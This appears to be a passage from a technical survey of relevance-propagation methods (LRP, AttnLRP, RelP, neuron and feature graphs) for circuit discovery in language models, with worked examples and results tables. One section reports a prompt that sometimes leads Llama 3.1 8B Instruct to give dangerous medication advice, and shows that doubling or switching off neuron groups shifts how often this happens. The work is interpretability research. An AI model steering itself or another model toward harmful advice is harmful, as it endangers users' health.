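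The researchers also used AttnLRP to find individual neurons in Phi-1.5, a small language model from Microsoft. Given "The ice bear lives in the", the model predicts "Arctic", and one of the most relevant neurons, in layer 17, responds to text about cold. They switched that neuron off and strongly amplified another, found with a prompt about children and sugar. The model then placed ice bears in a candy store. This confirms that the second neuron can steer the output towards sweets. It is weaker evidence that the first neuron's score is accurate, because the experiment changed both neurons together.

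### What freezing attention leaves out

With the attention weights frozen, LRP explains what information a head moved but not what determined those weights. In the toy head, setting the query to zero gives both tokens a weight of 0.5 and reduces the output from 0.76 to 0. The whole output depends on the query, yet the AH-rule gives it no relevance. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads also act on the name movers' queries, so the AH-rule gives no relevance to this effect.

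AttnLRP gives the query a score of 0.10, an improvement but still far from 0.76. It does worse when attention is more concentrated. With a query of 5, the first weight is 0.99995 and the output is almost exactly 1. The softmax is so flat there that the query's score drops to 0.0002, although setting the query to zero would still reduce the output to 0. Attribution patching misses important components for the same reason.

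AttnLRP also loses about half the relevance at each confident head. It splits relevance equally between the attention weights and the values, and the softmax's bias term absorbs nearly all of the weights' half. A path through three confident heads in a row keeps an eighth of its relevance, while a path along the residual stream keeps all of it. This could lower the ranking of early heads in a long circuit.

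You et al. compared the two treatments of attention on BERT. Their reference was leave-one-out, the change in the logit when they masked a single token.

| | Correlation with leave-one-out | Area between removal curves |
|---|---|---|
| Short reviews, frozen attention | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Short reviews, AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| Long reviews, frozen attention | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Long reviews, AttnLRP | 0.25 | 6.36 |

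Frozen attention agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did on short reviews, and about equally well on long ones. In the removal tests, AttnLRP had better curves on short reviews and frozen attention had better curves on long ones. Freezing one layer at a time helped most in the middle and late layers, while AttnLRP's rules could do better in early layers. You et al. suggest that the error comes from approximating the softmax by its gradient, and propose treating a whole attention block as one unit, but haven't tested this.

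Both studies score input tokens, so neither shows which treatment finds better circuits. The better treatment may also depend on the component. Freezing attention should make heads that supply content easier to find, because their relevance isn't halved at every later head, but it can't detect heads that only influence attention patterns. So far, circuit researchers have mostly frozen attention. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use the AH-rule in RelP, and Arora and colleagues do the same for neurons.

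### Explanations that ignore the later layers

A more basic objection is that methods like LRP may not explain the model's decision at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed replacing a network's learned weights with random ones, for example layer by layer from the output down, and checking whether the explanation changes. If the explanation stays the same, it can't depend on what those layers had learned.

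Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found in *When Explanations Lie* that several versions of LRP fail this test on image classifiers, and explained why mathematically. A rule that passes on only positive contributions multiplies the relevance by a non-negative matrix at each layer. A long product of such matrices generally approaches a rank-1 matrix, which maps every starting vector to a multiple of the same vector.

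A small example shows how fast this can happen. Suppose each layer sends 70% of the first neuron's relevance to the first input and 30% to the second, and sends 40% of the second neuron's relevance to the first input and 60% to the second. Starting with all the relevance on the first neuron, we get (0.70, 0.30) after one layer and (0.61, 0.39) after two. Starting with the second neuron, we get (0.40, 0.60) and then (0.52, 0.48). Each layer shrinks the gap between the two results to 30% of its previous size. After five layers the gap is about 0.002, so the explanation is practically the same whichever output we explain.

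In VGG-16, a convolutional network, the positive-only rule produced almost identical heat maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on a picture containing both animals. Heat maps for different classes often converged too under rules that gave negative contributions some weight. They did not converge under the 0-rule, because in networks of this kind it equals gradient times input, which keeps its negative values.

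Several of LRP's developers replied in Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They make three points against the randomization test:

- Random noise passes it almost perfectly, since two unrelated noise patterns look nothing alike. The test therefore favours noisy methods.
- Randomizing the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If those layers ignore a patch of grass, the grass should stay irrelevant whatever comes after.
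- In a network with residual connections, the output itself may hardly change. When they randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, the logits before and after remained clearly correlated, so a faithful explanation should also stay similar.

They also found that LRP beat gradient methods in tests that blur parts of the image and measure the effect on the prediction. But guided backpropagation also did well in those tests, and its heat maps don't change when the last layer of VGG-16 is randomized. A method can evidently find the important parts of an image without being sensitive to the last layer. Sixt and colleagues plausibly explain this by noting that most pictures in the standard datasets contain one object, so a map that highlights the object looks right for any class.

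Binder and colleagues make a good case against ranking methods by randomization tests alone, but their points don't justify the positive-only rule, which still gives nearly the same map for the cat and the dog. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets such maps more modestly, as showing the input information that the model used rather than scoring each input. Read this way, the maps would be little help with circuits, where we usually want to know why the model preferred one answer to another.

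The objection applies much less to the rules now used for language models. The 0-rule and the epsilon-rule keep negative contributions, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The frozen copy contains the weights of every later layer, and its gradient changes with them. The gamma-rule is an intermediate case, since a large γ brings it close to the positive-only rule. Anyone who uses it on a transformer can check it by explaining two different logits on the same prompt and seeing whether the scores differ.

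### Rules for position, and rules for any architecture

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that all these methods overlook how the model represents word order. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding. If an entry of the sum is 3, with 2 from the token and 1 from the position, then a relevance of 6 splits into 4 for the token and 2 for the position. Counting only the token's part would violate conservation. Ali and colleagues conserved relevance by scoring the sum, but this doesn't separate the two sources. Researchers studying circuits may well want to separate them, because a previous-token head, for instance, attends based on position.

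Llama, Pythia and many other models instead rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. Position then affects the output only through the attention scores, so it gets no relevance if the attention weights are frozen. Bakish and colleagues therefore build on AttnLRP. They assign half the relevance of each rotated query and key to the rotation, collect these amounts separately in each layer, and add up the positive ones.

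On film reviews with Llama 2 7B, this raised the score for adding the most relevant tokens first from 0.779 to 0.796. In the same test on Llama 3 8B, the score rose from 0.365 to 0.377 for multiple-choice questions and from 0.559 to 0.562 for predicting the next token of Wikipedia text. Positional relevance alone did about as well as AttnLRP, which suggests that it carries real information. But when the researchers added up the scores without collecting positive values separately in each layer, the method did worse than plain AttnLRP on three of the four measures for Llama 2. Discarding negative values also gives up conservation, the property that motivated the change.

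*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) addresses the need to write new LRP code for every architecture. Its method, DynamicLRP, attaches the rules to the elementary operations that a library such as PyTorch records when it runs a model. An operation can postpone dividing its relevance by leaving a "promise" that the algorithm resolves further along the graph of operations. DynamicLRP should make LRP easier to apply to unfamiliar models, but its scores may depend on how a programmer wrote the model, because dividing relevance equally between the factors of a product is sensitive to the order of multiplication.

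## Relevance patching of components

Relevance patching (RelP) uses the backward pass of LRP to estimate the results of activation patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues created it by changing one factor in the formula for attribution patching, so RelP is both a correction to attribution patching and an application of LRP.

### Replacing the gradient

Attribution patching multiplies the change in a component's activation by the gradient of the metric. RelP multiplies the same change by an LRP coefficient $\rho_n$:

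$$I_{\mathrm{RelP}}(n) = \big(n(x_{cf}) - n(x_{clean})\big)^{\top}\rho_n(x_{clean})$$

The coefficient $\rho_n$ is the factor by which LRP multiplies an activation $n$ to get its relevance, $n^{\top}\rho_n$. With the rules used here, $\rho_n$ is the gradient of the metric in the frozen copy of the model.

Suppose a head outputs (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0, 1) on the counterfactual prompt, and its coefficient is (1.5, −1). Its relevance is 3 − 1 = 2. The activation difference is (−2, 0), so the RelP score is −3, meaning that patching the head is predicted to lower the metric by 3. The second entry doesn't affect the score because it is the same on both prompts.

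### What the code detaches

The PyTorch function `detach` returns a number unchanged but makes the backward pass treat it as a constant. With it, RelP takes four steps:

1. Run the counterfactual prompt and store every component's output.
2. Run the clean prompt with the chosen quantities detached, and store the outputs again.
3. Run one backward pass from the metric, which gives the coefficients of all components.
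4. Multiply each coefficient by the activation difference and sum over the entries of the vector.

The paper lists a rule for each kind of layer, but its experiments didn't use all of them:

| Operation | Detached quantity | Rule used for GPT-2 and Pythia | Rule used for Qwen2 and Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm or RMSNorm | The denominator | Yes | Yes |
| GELU or SiLU | The gate, $\Phi(x)$ or $\sigma(x)$ | Yes | Yes |
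| Linear layer | Nothing (0-rule) | Yes | Yes |
| Product in a gated MLP | Half of the product | No such product | Yes |
| Attention | The attention weights | No | No |

LayerNorm's mean stays attached to the gradient graph, so a component that adds the same number to every entry of the residual stream scores zero. This is correct because LayerNorm subtracts that number. Detaching doesn't change the forward pass, so a quick test of the code is to check that the logits match the original model's.

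The last row matters most because the name RelP covers two methods, and only one can detect a component whose sole effect is on attention weights. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues describe the AH-rule, which freezes attention weights, but in their experiments they kept the ordinary gradient of the softmax. Queries and keys can therefore receive credit, including credit for the S-inhibition heads' effect on where the name movers attend, but relevance isn't conserved at attention layers. Arora and colleagues, and the later studies that follow them, do freeze the attention weights.

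### With and without a second prompt

When no matched prompt exists, Arora and colleagues replace the activation difference with the activation itself, which is equivalent to using a baseline of zero. This unpaired score is the component's relevance, 2 in the example above. It needs no activations from a second prompt, although the metric may still compare the right answer with a chosen wrong one. Their paired version subtracts in the opposite order, so the head would score 3 rather than −3. A positive score therefore means that the component supports the answer in both versions.

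In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice between paired and unpaired scores matters for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B. Their prompts were pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", which call for "is" and "are". The two kinds of scores gave the same ranking of the top 50 neurons and shared 944 of the top 1,024.

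The balance of the data may explain part of this close match. Yao and colleagues averaged signed scores over 400 pairs with a balanced number of singular and plural subjects, and their metric always counts a push towards the correct verb as positive. Suppose a neuron pushes "is" over "are" by 1 on every sentence. It scores 1 on singular sentences and −1 on plural ones, so its average is 0 even without a second prompt. In a task where the correct answer never switches between the two options, these scores don't cancel, so generic components could rank much higher in the unpaired version.

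### Correlation with activation patching

The main test of RelP used 100 pairs of IOI prompts. In each pair, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues exchanged the subject and the indirect object and left all other tokens alone. They patched the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs of eight models, then calculated the Pearson correlation between the true effects and the estimates from attribution patching (AtP) and RelP:

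| Model | MLP, AtP | MLP, RelP | Attention, AtP | Attention, RelP | Residual stream, AtP | Residual stream, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
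| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 small. On average, the correlation rose from 0.48 to 0.93 for MLPs and from 0.61 to 0.84 for the residual stream. For attention outputs it rose from 0.82 to 0.91, but GPT-2 large and Qwen2-7B account for about 90% of that gain. In five of the other six models, the improvement was between 0.005 and 0.032. These small gains aren't surprising, since the experiments applied no special rule to attention.

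The results are weakest in Qwen2-7B, the largest model. RelP's correlation of 0.622 for MLPs there means that its scores account for about 39% of the variance in the true effects. One model isn't enough to tell whether size is the cause, but the near-perfect figures for GPT-2 may not carry over to models of this size or larger.

A Pearson correlation also ignores scale, so a method that doubled every effect would still get a 1. A single large error can lower it sharply. Suppose five MLPs have effects of 3, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and a method gets them all right except the first, which it scores as 0. The correlation is only 0.09. So the correlation of 0.006 for GPT-2 large doesn't necessarily mean that attribution patching was wrong about most of its MLPs.

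### Why gradients fail at the residual stream and the first MLP

Nanda had already noticed that attribution patching does badly on the residual stream, and explained this by its large activations combined with the nonlinearity of LayerNorm. Patching one head changes only one term of the sum that makes up the residual stream, whereas patching the stream itself replaces the whole vector at that position. The gradient poorly approximates the effect of such a large change.

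The normalization example from the discussion of LRP makes this concrete. A layer divides $x = (4, 3)$ by its length, 5, and the output is 10 times the first entry of the result, which is 8. The ordinary gradient is (0.72, −0.96). With the length frozen, it is (2, 0). Replacing $x$ with other vectors gives the following effects:

| Replacement for (4, 3) | True effect | Attribution patching | RelP |
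|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | −2 | −1.68 | −2 |
| (−4, 3) | −16 | −5.76 | −16 |
| (−3, −4) | −14 | 1.68 | −14 |
| (8, 6) | 0 | 0 | 8 |

RelP is exact in the first three rows because the replacement has the same length as the original, so freezing the length introduces no error. Attribution patching is close for the small change, underestimates the second effect by almost two thirds, and gets the sign of the third wrong. Attribution patching is more accurate in the last row, where the vector is doubled. Doubling changes only the vector's length, which normalization removes, but RelP estimates a large effect. RelP should therefore work best when the two prompts produce residual vectors of similar length, which is plausible for IOI prompts that differ only in the order of two names.

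The rule for activation functions involves a similar trade-off. The gradient follows the tangent to the function, while the frozen gate follows the straight line from zero through the current point. If a GELU neuron's input falls from 1 to 0, its output falls by 0.84. The frozen gate predicts this fall exactly, while the gradient predicts 1.08. But if the input rises from 1 to 3, the output rises by 2.15, and the gradient's estimate of 2.17 is much closer than the frozen gate's 1.68.

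The first MLP of GPT-2 small acts as an extension of the embedding, adding information about the current token that later layers rely on. Exchanging two names changes much of its output at those positions, and the change passes through every later layer. Nanda found linear estimates unreliable for this MLP. In the heat maps that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues plotted for GPT-2 small, RelP follows its true effects much more closely. Because those effects are large, correcting this one error could account for a good part of the jump from 0.195 to 0.992.

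RelP doesn't fix the softmax saturation that Kramár and colleagues identified as a cause of missed components. The version tested on IOI uses the ordinary softmax gradient, and the version with frozen attention uses no softmax gradient.

### Comparison with integrated gradients

Integrated gradients reduces the same errors by averaging several gradients. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared it with RelP on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, using learned features from Marks and colleagues as nodes. Their prompts had three forms. One prompt was "The secretaries near the cars", after which the model should prefer "have" to "has". They used 300 examples to find the circuits and 100 others to test them. They left the first third of each circuit out of the test because early components often respond to particular words that may not recur.

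With one backward pass, RelP found feature circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with 10 steps. It did somewhat better than integrated gradients when the nodes were neurons, and also when they were features and the researchers removed the error nodes of attention and MLP layers. An error node holds whatever the learned features fail to reconstruct. With either method, about 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while accounting for half took roughly 1,500 neurons. So on this task RelP mainly saves computation, and the choice of nodes affects circuit size far more than the choice of scoring method.

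A larger comparison found much less agreement. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) scored the heads and MLP blocks of five models on six tasks with RelP and with EAP-IG. The two sets of scores had an average rank correlation of 0.36. For each task, the researchers kept the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. The two methods' circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.23, meaning that 23% of the components in either circuit were in both. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, with an index of 0.56.

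Neither method was clearly better in the ablation tests. Removing an EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy more than removing a matched random set of components did, by an average of 56% of the full model's accuracy. For RelP the figure was 11%. But the EAP-IG circuits were barely task-specific. On average, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With RelP the difference was 5.4 points, which is still small. EAP-IG apparently selects general-purpose MLP blocks, as MLP blocks made up over 90% of its circuits in the two Gemma 2 models.

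The methods also differed in more than how they treat gradients. Li and Subramani froze attention in RelP and took its coefficients from the counterfactual run, so its scores estimate the effect of restoring clean activations. EAP-IG averaged gradients at five points between the two prompts. For a component that interacts strongly with others, the two methods' scores can differ even if both estimates are accurate. Without exact patching as a reference, the low correlation doesn't show which ranking is more accurate.

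### Pruning a model by relevance

LRP can also find circuits without an activation difference, by removing whatever has little relevance. Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, did this for single weights as well as for neurons and heads. The relevance of the weight $w_{ij}$ is the amount that LRP sends through it, from neuron $j$ back to input $i$:

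$$R_{w_{ij}} = \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

One method scores each weight's relevance using the epsilon-rule for linear layers and AttnLRP for attention, averages the scores over a set of reference texts, and sets the lowest-scoring weights to zero. This leaves the same set of parameters for every input, unlike circuits that treat each token position separately.

The choice of reference texts determines what the pruning preserves. Using 128 samples of ordinary web text, the researchers removed half the weights of three models with LRP and with Wanda, a pruning method that multiplies the size of each weight by the size of its input. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 5.48 to 7.14 with LRP and 6.94 with Wanda for Llama 2 7B, and from 6.13 to 9.82 with LRP and 9.86 with Wanda for Llama 3 8B. Average accuracy on seven tasks was 0.8 to 1.9 points lower with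 LRP than with Wanda on all three models. Wanda does not use the model's output, so explaining the output evidently brings little advantage for general compression.

With IOI prompts as the reference, the relevant weights should form a circuit for that task. In OPT-125m, the researchers could remove more MLP weights before performance fell when they chose the weights with LRP than with Wanda or plain gradients, using the best settings for each method. But every method did poorly at removing whole attention heads. The researchers take this to mean that the task needs all the heads together. That would be surprising, because the IOI circuit found in GPT-2 small has only 26 heads. Another possible explanation is that pruning is a form of zero ablation, which also removes a head's average output. The researchers didn't compare their circuits with the results of activation patching.

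In another experiment, the researchers looked for the cause of unwanted behaviour by subtracting each component's relevance on unwanted outputs from its relevance on ordinary text. They used 93 prompts to which OPT-125m gave highly toxic replies, and removed the neurons that mattered most for these replies and least for ordinary text. Removing 100 neurons, about 0.3% of those in the MLPs, lowered the average toxicity of the replies without raising perplexity. Removing about 7,000 weights (0.03%) similarly reduced repetitive text. The reported changes are for the prompts used to choose the neurons and weights, so they don't show that the behaviour would decrease on new prompts.

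### Reading out early layers

The altered backward pass is also useful outside circuit discovery. A Jacobian lens translates an activation in the middle of a model into a list of words by replacing all the later layers with their average gradient. Its lists for early layers are often unintelligible. In August 2026, researchers substituted LRP coefficients for the gradients and got clearer lists in all but the smallest models they tried. For the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", "Japan" appeared at layer 2 instead of layer 14. They froze normalization and the gates of the MLPs but, like Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, left attention unchanged. Gradients pass through the most nonlinear steps on their way to early layers, so clearer lists there fit the idea that the rules prevent errors from accumulating.

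### Choosing the rules

Attribution patching works on any differentiable model, but RelP needs a rule for every nonlinear operation. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues acknowledge this extra work and suspect that better rules for attention would improve their results there. If a rule is missing, the software uses the ordinary gradient without raising an error. Omitting the half rule in a gated MLP, for instance, would double the relevance that passes through it.

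The ranking can also depend on which paths credit is allowed to take through the model. When Yao and colleagues scored a neuron, they detached the outputs of all other MLPs, so that credit could pass only through attention and the residual stream. Without this step, 42 of the top 50 neurons were the same, but only 356 of the top 1,024 were. Switching from paired to unpaired scores changed the ranking far less. Detaching the MLPs undervalues neurons that act through later MLPs, while leaving them attached can credit both a neuron and the later ones that pass on its effect. All 18 neurons in the final circuit ranked in the top 35 either way, so the choice matters most for large circuits that include many weakly scored neurons.

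All the RelP circuits described here come from tasks with short, known answers, such as a name or a verb form. Free-form text has no single metric from which to start the backward pass, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues leave it to future work. Yao and colleagues treat high RelP scores as hypotheses, and test each neuron with ablation and patching before accepting it into the circuit.

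## Scoring edges and drawing graphs of neurons or features

A relevance score for a component doesn't show where the component got its information or which later components used it. Two neurons can have the same relevance for the answer "Austin" even if one responds to Texas and the other promotes names of capital cities. To find out whether the first feeds the second, we need a score for the edge between them.

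### From a relevance score to an edge weight

Arora and colleagues score an edge in the same way as a node, but with a later neuron in place of the model's output. For a source neuron with activation $v_s$ and a target neuron with activation $v_t$, the edge score is

$$e_{s\to t} = v_s\,\frac{\partial v_t}{\partial v_s}$$

where the derivative comes from the frozen copy of the model. This is the part of the target's activation that the source supplied.

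A large edge score is of little interest if the target itself barely affects the answer. The researchers therefore rescale the score by the target's own relevance $R_t$ and call the result the attribution flow:

$$\mathrm{flow}_{s\to t} = \frac{e_{s\to t}}{v_t}\,R_t$$

If a source supplies a quarter of the activation of a neuron with a relevance of 6, the flow is 1.5. The division also works for negative activations, which neurons in gated MLPs can have. A source that contributes −1 to an activation of −4 also supplies a quarter of it. Dividing by a small $v_t$ causes no problem because $R_t$ is $v_t$ times a gradient, so $v_t$ cancels. The flow is the source's activation multiplied by two gradients, one from source to target and one from target to output.

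The effects of attention heads are part of the edges in these graphs, and the heads are not nodes, because a head with frozen attention weights only copies and transforms vectors. An edge between neurons at different positions may combine the effects of several heads, and the graph doesn't show which heads were involved or why they attended where they did.

### Direct and total edges

Suppose neuron A has an activation of 2. Neuron B adds 1 from the token embedding to A's activation, giving 3. Neuron C computes 0.5A + B = 4, and the output is 1.5C = 6. Then C has a relevance of 6, and A and B each have a relevance of 4.5.

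If we count the path through B, the derivative of C with respect to A is the total effect, 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. To get the direct effect, 0.5, the software stops the gradient at the outputs of the MLPs between source and target.

| Edge | Direct score | Direct flow | Total score | Total flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| B → C | 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| A → C | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |

The direct flows into C add up to C's relevance, 6, and the direct flows out of A add up to A's relevance, 4.5. The total flows into C add up to 9, because they count the path from A through B twice. A graph that already contains B should therefore use direct edges.

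Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They took the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores, ranked the edges between them, and kept the strongest. A neuron dropped out when it had lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges. Direct RelP edges did better at every circuit size than total RelP edges and edges from integrated gradients with 10 steps. They reached a faithfulness of over 80% with about 100,000 edges, which the paper describes as 10% of the candidates. (It also gives a maximum of 500,000 candidates per example, which would make the share 20%.)

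That is still about 100 edges per neuron, far too many to read. The test may also measure the edges only indirectly, because the paper's ablation formula sets whole neurons, not single edges, to their means. If the experiment followed that formula, removing an edge had no effect until a neuron lost its last input or output.

The choice between direct and total effects also changed the ranking of neurons in Pythia-1B, mostly below the top 50. But both rankings supported Yao and colleagues' main conclusion that the agreement circuit becomes sparser during training. The top 16 neurons supplied between 11% and 18% of what the top 1,024 added to the attention heads' effect early in training, and between 52% and 66% by the end.

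### Why neurons can be enough

Many researchers consider neurons poor nodes for a circuit because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because they used the entries of the MLP's output vector, after the final matrix multiplication, and scored them with integrated gradients.

The true neurons are the values before that multiplication. Each one passes through the nonlinearity separately, which encourages meaningful quantities to align with individual neurons. The entries of the output vector are under no such pressure. With integrated gradients, circuits of true neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output entries. With RelP, they were about as small as circuits of features learned by sparse autoencoders.

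About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness on four kinds of subject-verb agreement sentences, and ablating them removed nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb. These neurons are a very small share of the roughly 459,000 that Llama 3.1 8B has at each token position. The count covers only MLP neurons, so it excludes the attention heads that carry the subject's number to the verb.

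The most relevant neurons fit the task of making the verb agree with its subject. In sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", the relevant neurons at the subject were mostly in the middle layers, and one of them responds to plural nouns in several languages. The relevant neurons at the last position, where the model chooses the verb form, were mostly in the final layers. The automatic descriptions were often less clear. One neuron's description mentions the Portuguese word "podem" (they can), and the researchers saw its link to plural subjects only when they read the texts that activate the neuron.

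Sparsity also depends on the model's training. Yao and colleagues counted how many neurons at the subject they needed to account for half of the effect on agreement in Pythia-1B. The number fell from 555 at training step 2,000 to 31 at step 143,000, although the model already performed the task just as well at the earlier step, with 99% accuracy. The main route also moved from a head in layer 15 to one in layer 13. Their final circuit of 18 neurons and the layer 13 head therefore describes the finished model, not earlier versions of it.

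### The Dallas graph

To test whether a neuron graph can reveal intermediate steps, Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Anthropic researchers had studied a similar question using learned features and found that the model they studied first identifies Texas and then Austin.

The researchers started from the sum of the five highest logits and kept neurons that supplied at least 0.5% of it. They left out 12 neurons that were active on every task. From the remaining 257 neurons, they selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups in the Anthropic study.

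They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Five of the six groups changed the model's top answer, mostly in the expected way. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, led the model to name the capitals of other states. In a separate test on 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of the capital in most cases.

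Scaling the "state" group did not change the answer at any reported factor. Other parts of the model may compensate for its neurons, or the word "capital" may already provide enough information. The metric could also inflate such a group's score, because a neuron that raises all five logits equally gets credit without affecting which one is highest. The five successes are good evidence that those neurons matter, but weaker evidence that the graph as a whole is right, since the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and picked a factor for each group.

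### Grouping neurons automatically

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the manual steps with software. For each neuron in a graph, it computes how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each candidate answer. It groups neurons that have similar profiles for both, and a language model writes a description of each group. A second model then tries to predict the group's scores from the description alone, to measure how good the description is.

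On eight groups from the Dallas graph, the automatic descriptions predicted the input scores about as well as a human expert's did (a mean correlation of 0.77 against 0.78). They predicted the effects on the output better than the expert's did (0.81 against 0.65).

The full procedure sorted the neurons from all the capital questions into 64 groups. On the Dallas question, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting one group to zero made "Texas" the top answer at 93.4%. Removing another, labelled "Dallas Texas", reduced "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Most of the groups had little effect when removed one at a time, so the graph includes many neurons that the model can do without if the other groups remain.

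A harder test used a prompt that sometimes gets the same model to give dangerous advice about medication. The researchers traced many variants of the prompt and correlated each group's score with how often the variant produced harmful advice. They then switched groups off or doubled them on the original prompt, which led to harmful answers 28% of the time:

| Label of the group | Correlation with harmful advice | Harmful when off | Harmful when doubled |
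|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

The two groups with the strongest correlations behaved as expected. Switching off the other three had the opposite effect from what their correlations suggested. Removing "medication safety deflection", for instance, stopped the harmful answers altogether. A group's label and score are useful for choosing what to test, but they don't reliably predict the result.

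### Tracing learned features without patching

Graphs of learned features came before the neuron graphs and rely on the same freezing. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) studied a small transformer that had learned to make legal moves in the board game Othello. They wanted to avoid patching because it has side effects and would need many runs to cover thousands of features.

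One method uses sparse autoencoders trained on everything that writes to the residual stream (the embeddings, attention outputs and MLP outputs). Each residual vector then becomes a sum of features from earlier layers, plus whatever the autoencoders fail to reconstruct. Starting from a logit or a feature, the method divides its value among these earlier features and repeats this for the largest contributors. In a model trained on a board game, the features were interpretable. Some responded to a move on a particular square and others to the state of the board.

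Attention is easy to trace in this way once its weights are constant. For an MLP, the researchers freeze the gate of the activation function. If an earlier feature has activation $c_k$ and direction $d_k$, its contribution to a later MLP feature is

$$w_e\,W_{out}\big(\sigma(W_{in}x)\odot W_{in}\,c_k d_k\big)$$

where $w_e$ is the direction that the later feature reads from the MLP's output and $\sigma(W_{in}x)$ is the gate at its current value. RelP later adopted the same rule for activation functions. A drawback is that the gates change with every input, so an edge found on one board may have a different strength, or even the opposite sign, on another.

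### Replacing the MLPs

Transcoders remove this dependence on the gates. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation from itself, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, using a small number of active features. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, put transcoders in place of the MLPs of GPT-2 small. If feature $i$ has activation $f_i$ and writes in direction $d_i$, and a later feature $j$ reads in direction $w_j$, the direct edge between them at the same position is

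$$f_i\,(w_j \cdot d_i)$$

The product in brackets depends only on the weights, apart from the divisor in the normalization. An edge with a product of 0.5 contributes 1 when the source's activation is 2, and 2 when it is 4. A connection found on one prompt should therefore work the same way on others, which is not true of connections that pass through an ordinary MLP.

One example is a feature that is active inside square brackets. In a sequence with nested brackets, an opening-bracket feature supplied 104% of the inside-bracket feature's activation just after the first bracket, and 314% after the inner bracket had closed. The shares exceed 100% because other features, especially one for closing brackets, reduce the activation. On average, 84% of the opening-bracket contribution came through a single attention head.

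Ge and colleagues trace important attention scores separately, as pairs of features. In a sentence containing "WebM" twice, a head copies the "M" after the second "Web". It attends to the first "M" mainly because a feature for "Web" at the current position matches a feature for "the previous token was Web" at that "M". This explains the attention, which freezing the attention weights leaves unexplained, but someone has to choose which scores to trace.

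One way to prune the graph is to stop the gradient at a node as soon as its score falls below the threshold, so that earlier nodes get no credit for paths through removed nodes. On 20 IOI prompts, this recovered more of the logit than pruning after the backward pass did, at every circuit size tested. The recovered logit is the sum of the scores at the graph's starting points, so measuring it requires no ablation and can't trigger backup heads. Because nothing is ablated, it also doesn't test whether the original model could perform the task with only these components.

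### Attribution graphs and reconstruction error

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic built on these ideas in 2025 with attribution graphs. Their cross-layer transcoders let a feature read from one layer and write to all later ones, whereas separate dictionaries for each layer may have to learn the same feature repeatedly. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes how the graphs come from a replacement model for a single prompt, with frozen attention patterns and normalization denominators.

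No transcoder reproduces an MLP exactly. Suppose one entry of an MLP's output is 10 and the transcoder predicts 8. The replacement model adds the missing 2 as a constant error node, so its output matches the original model's on this prompt. An error node affects later features but has no inputs and no interpretation, so any path traced back to it ends there.

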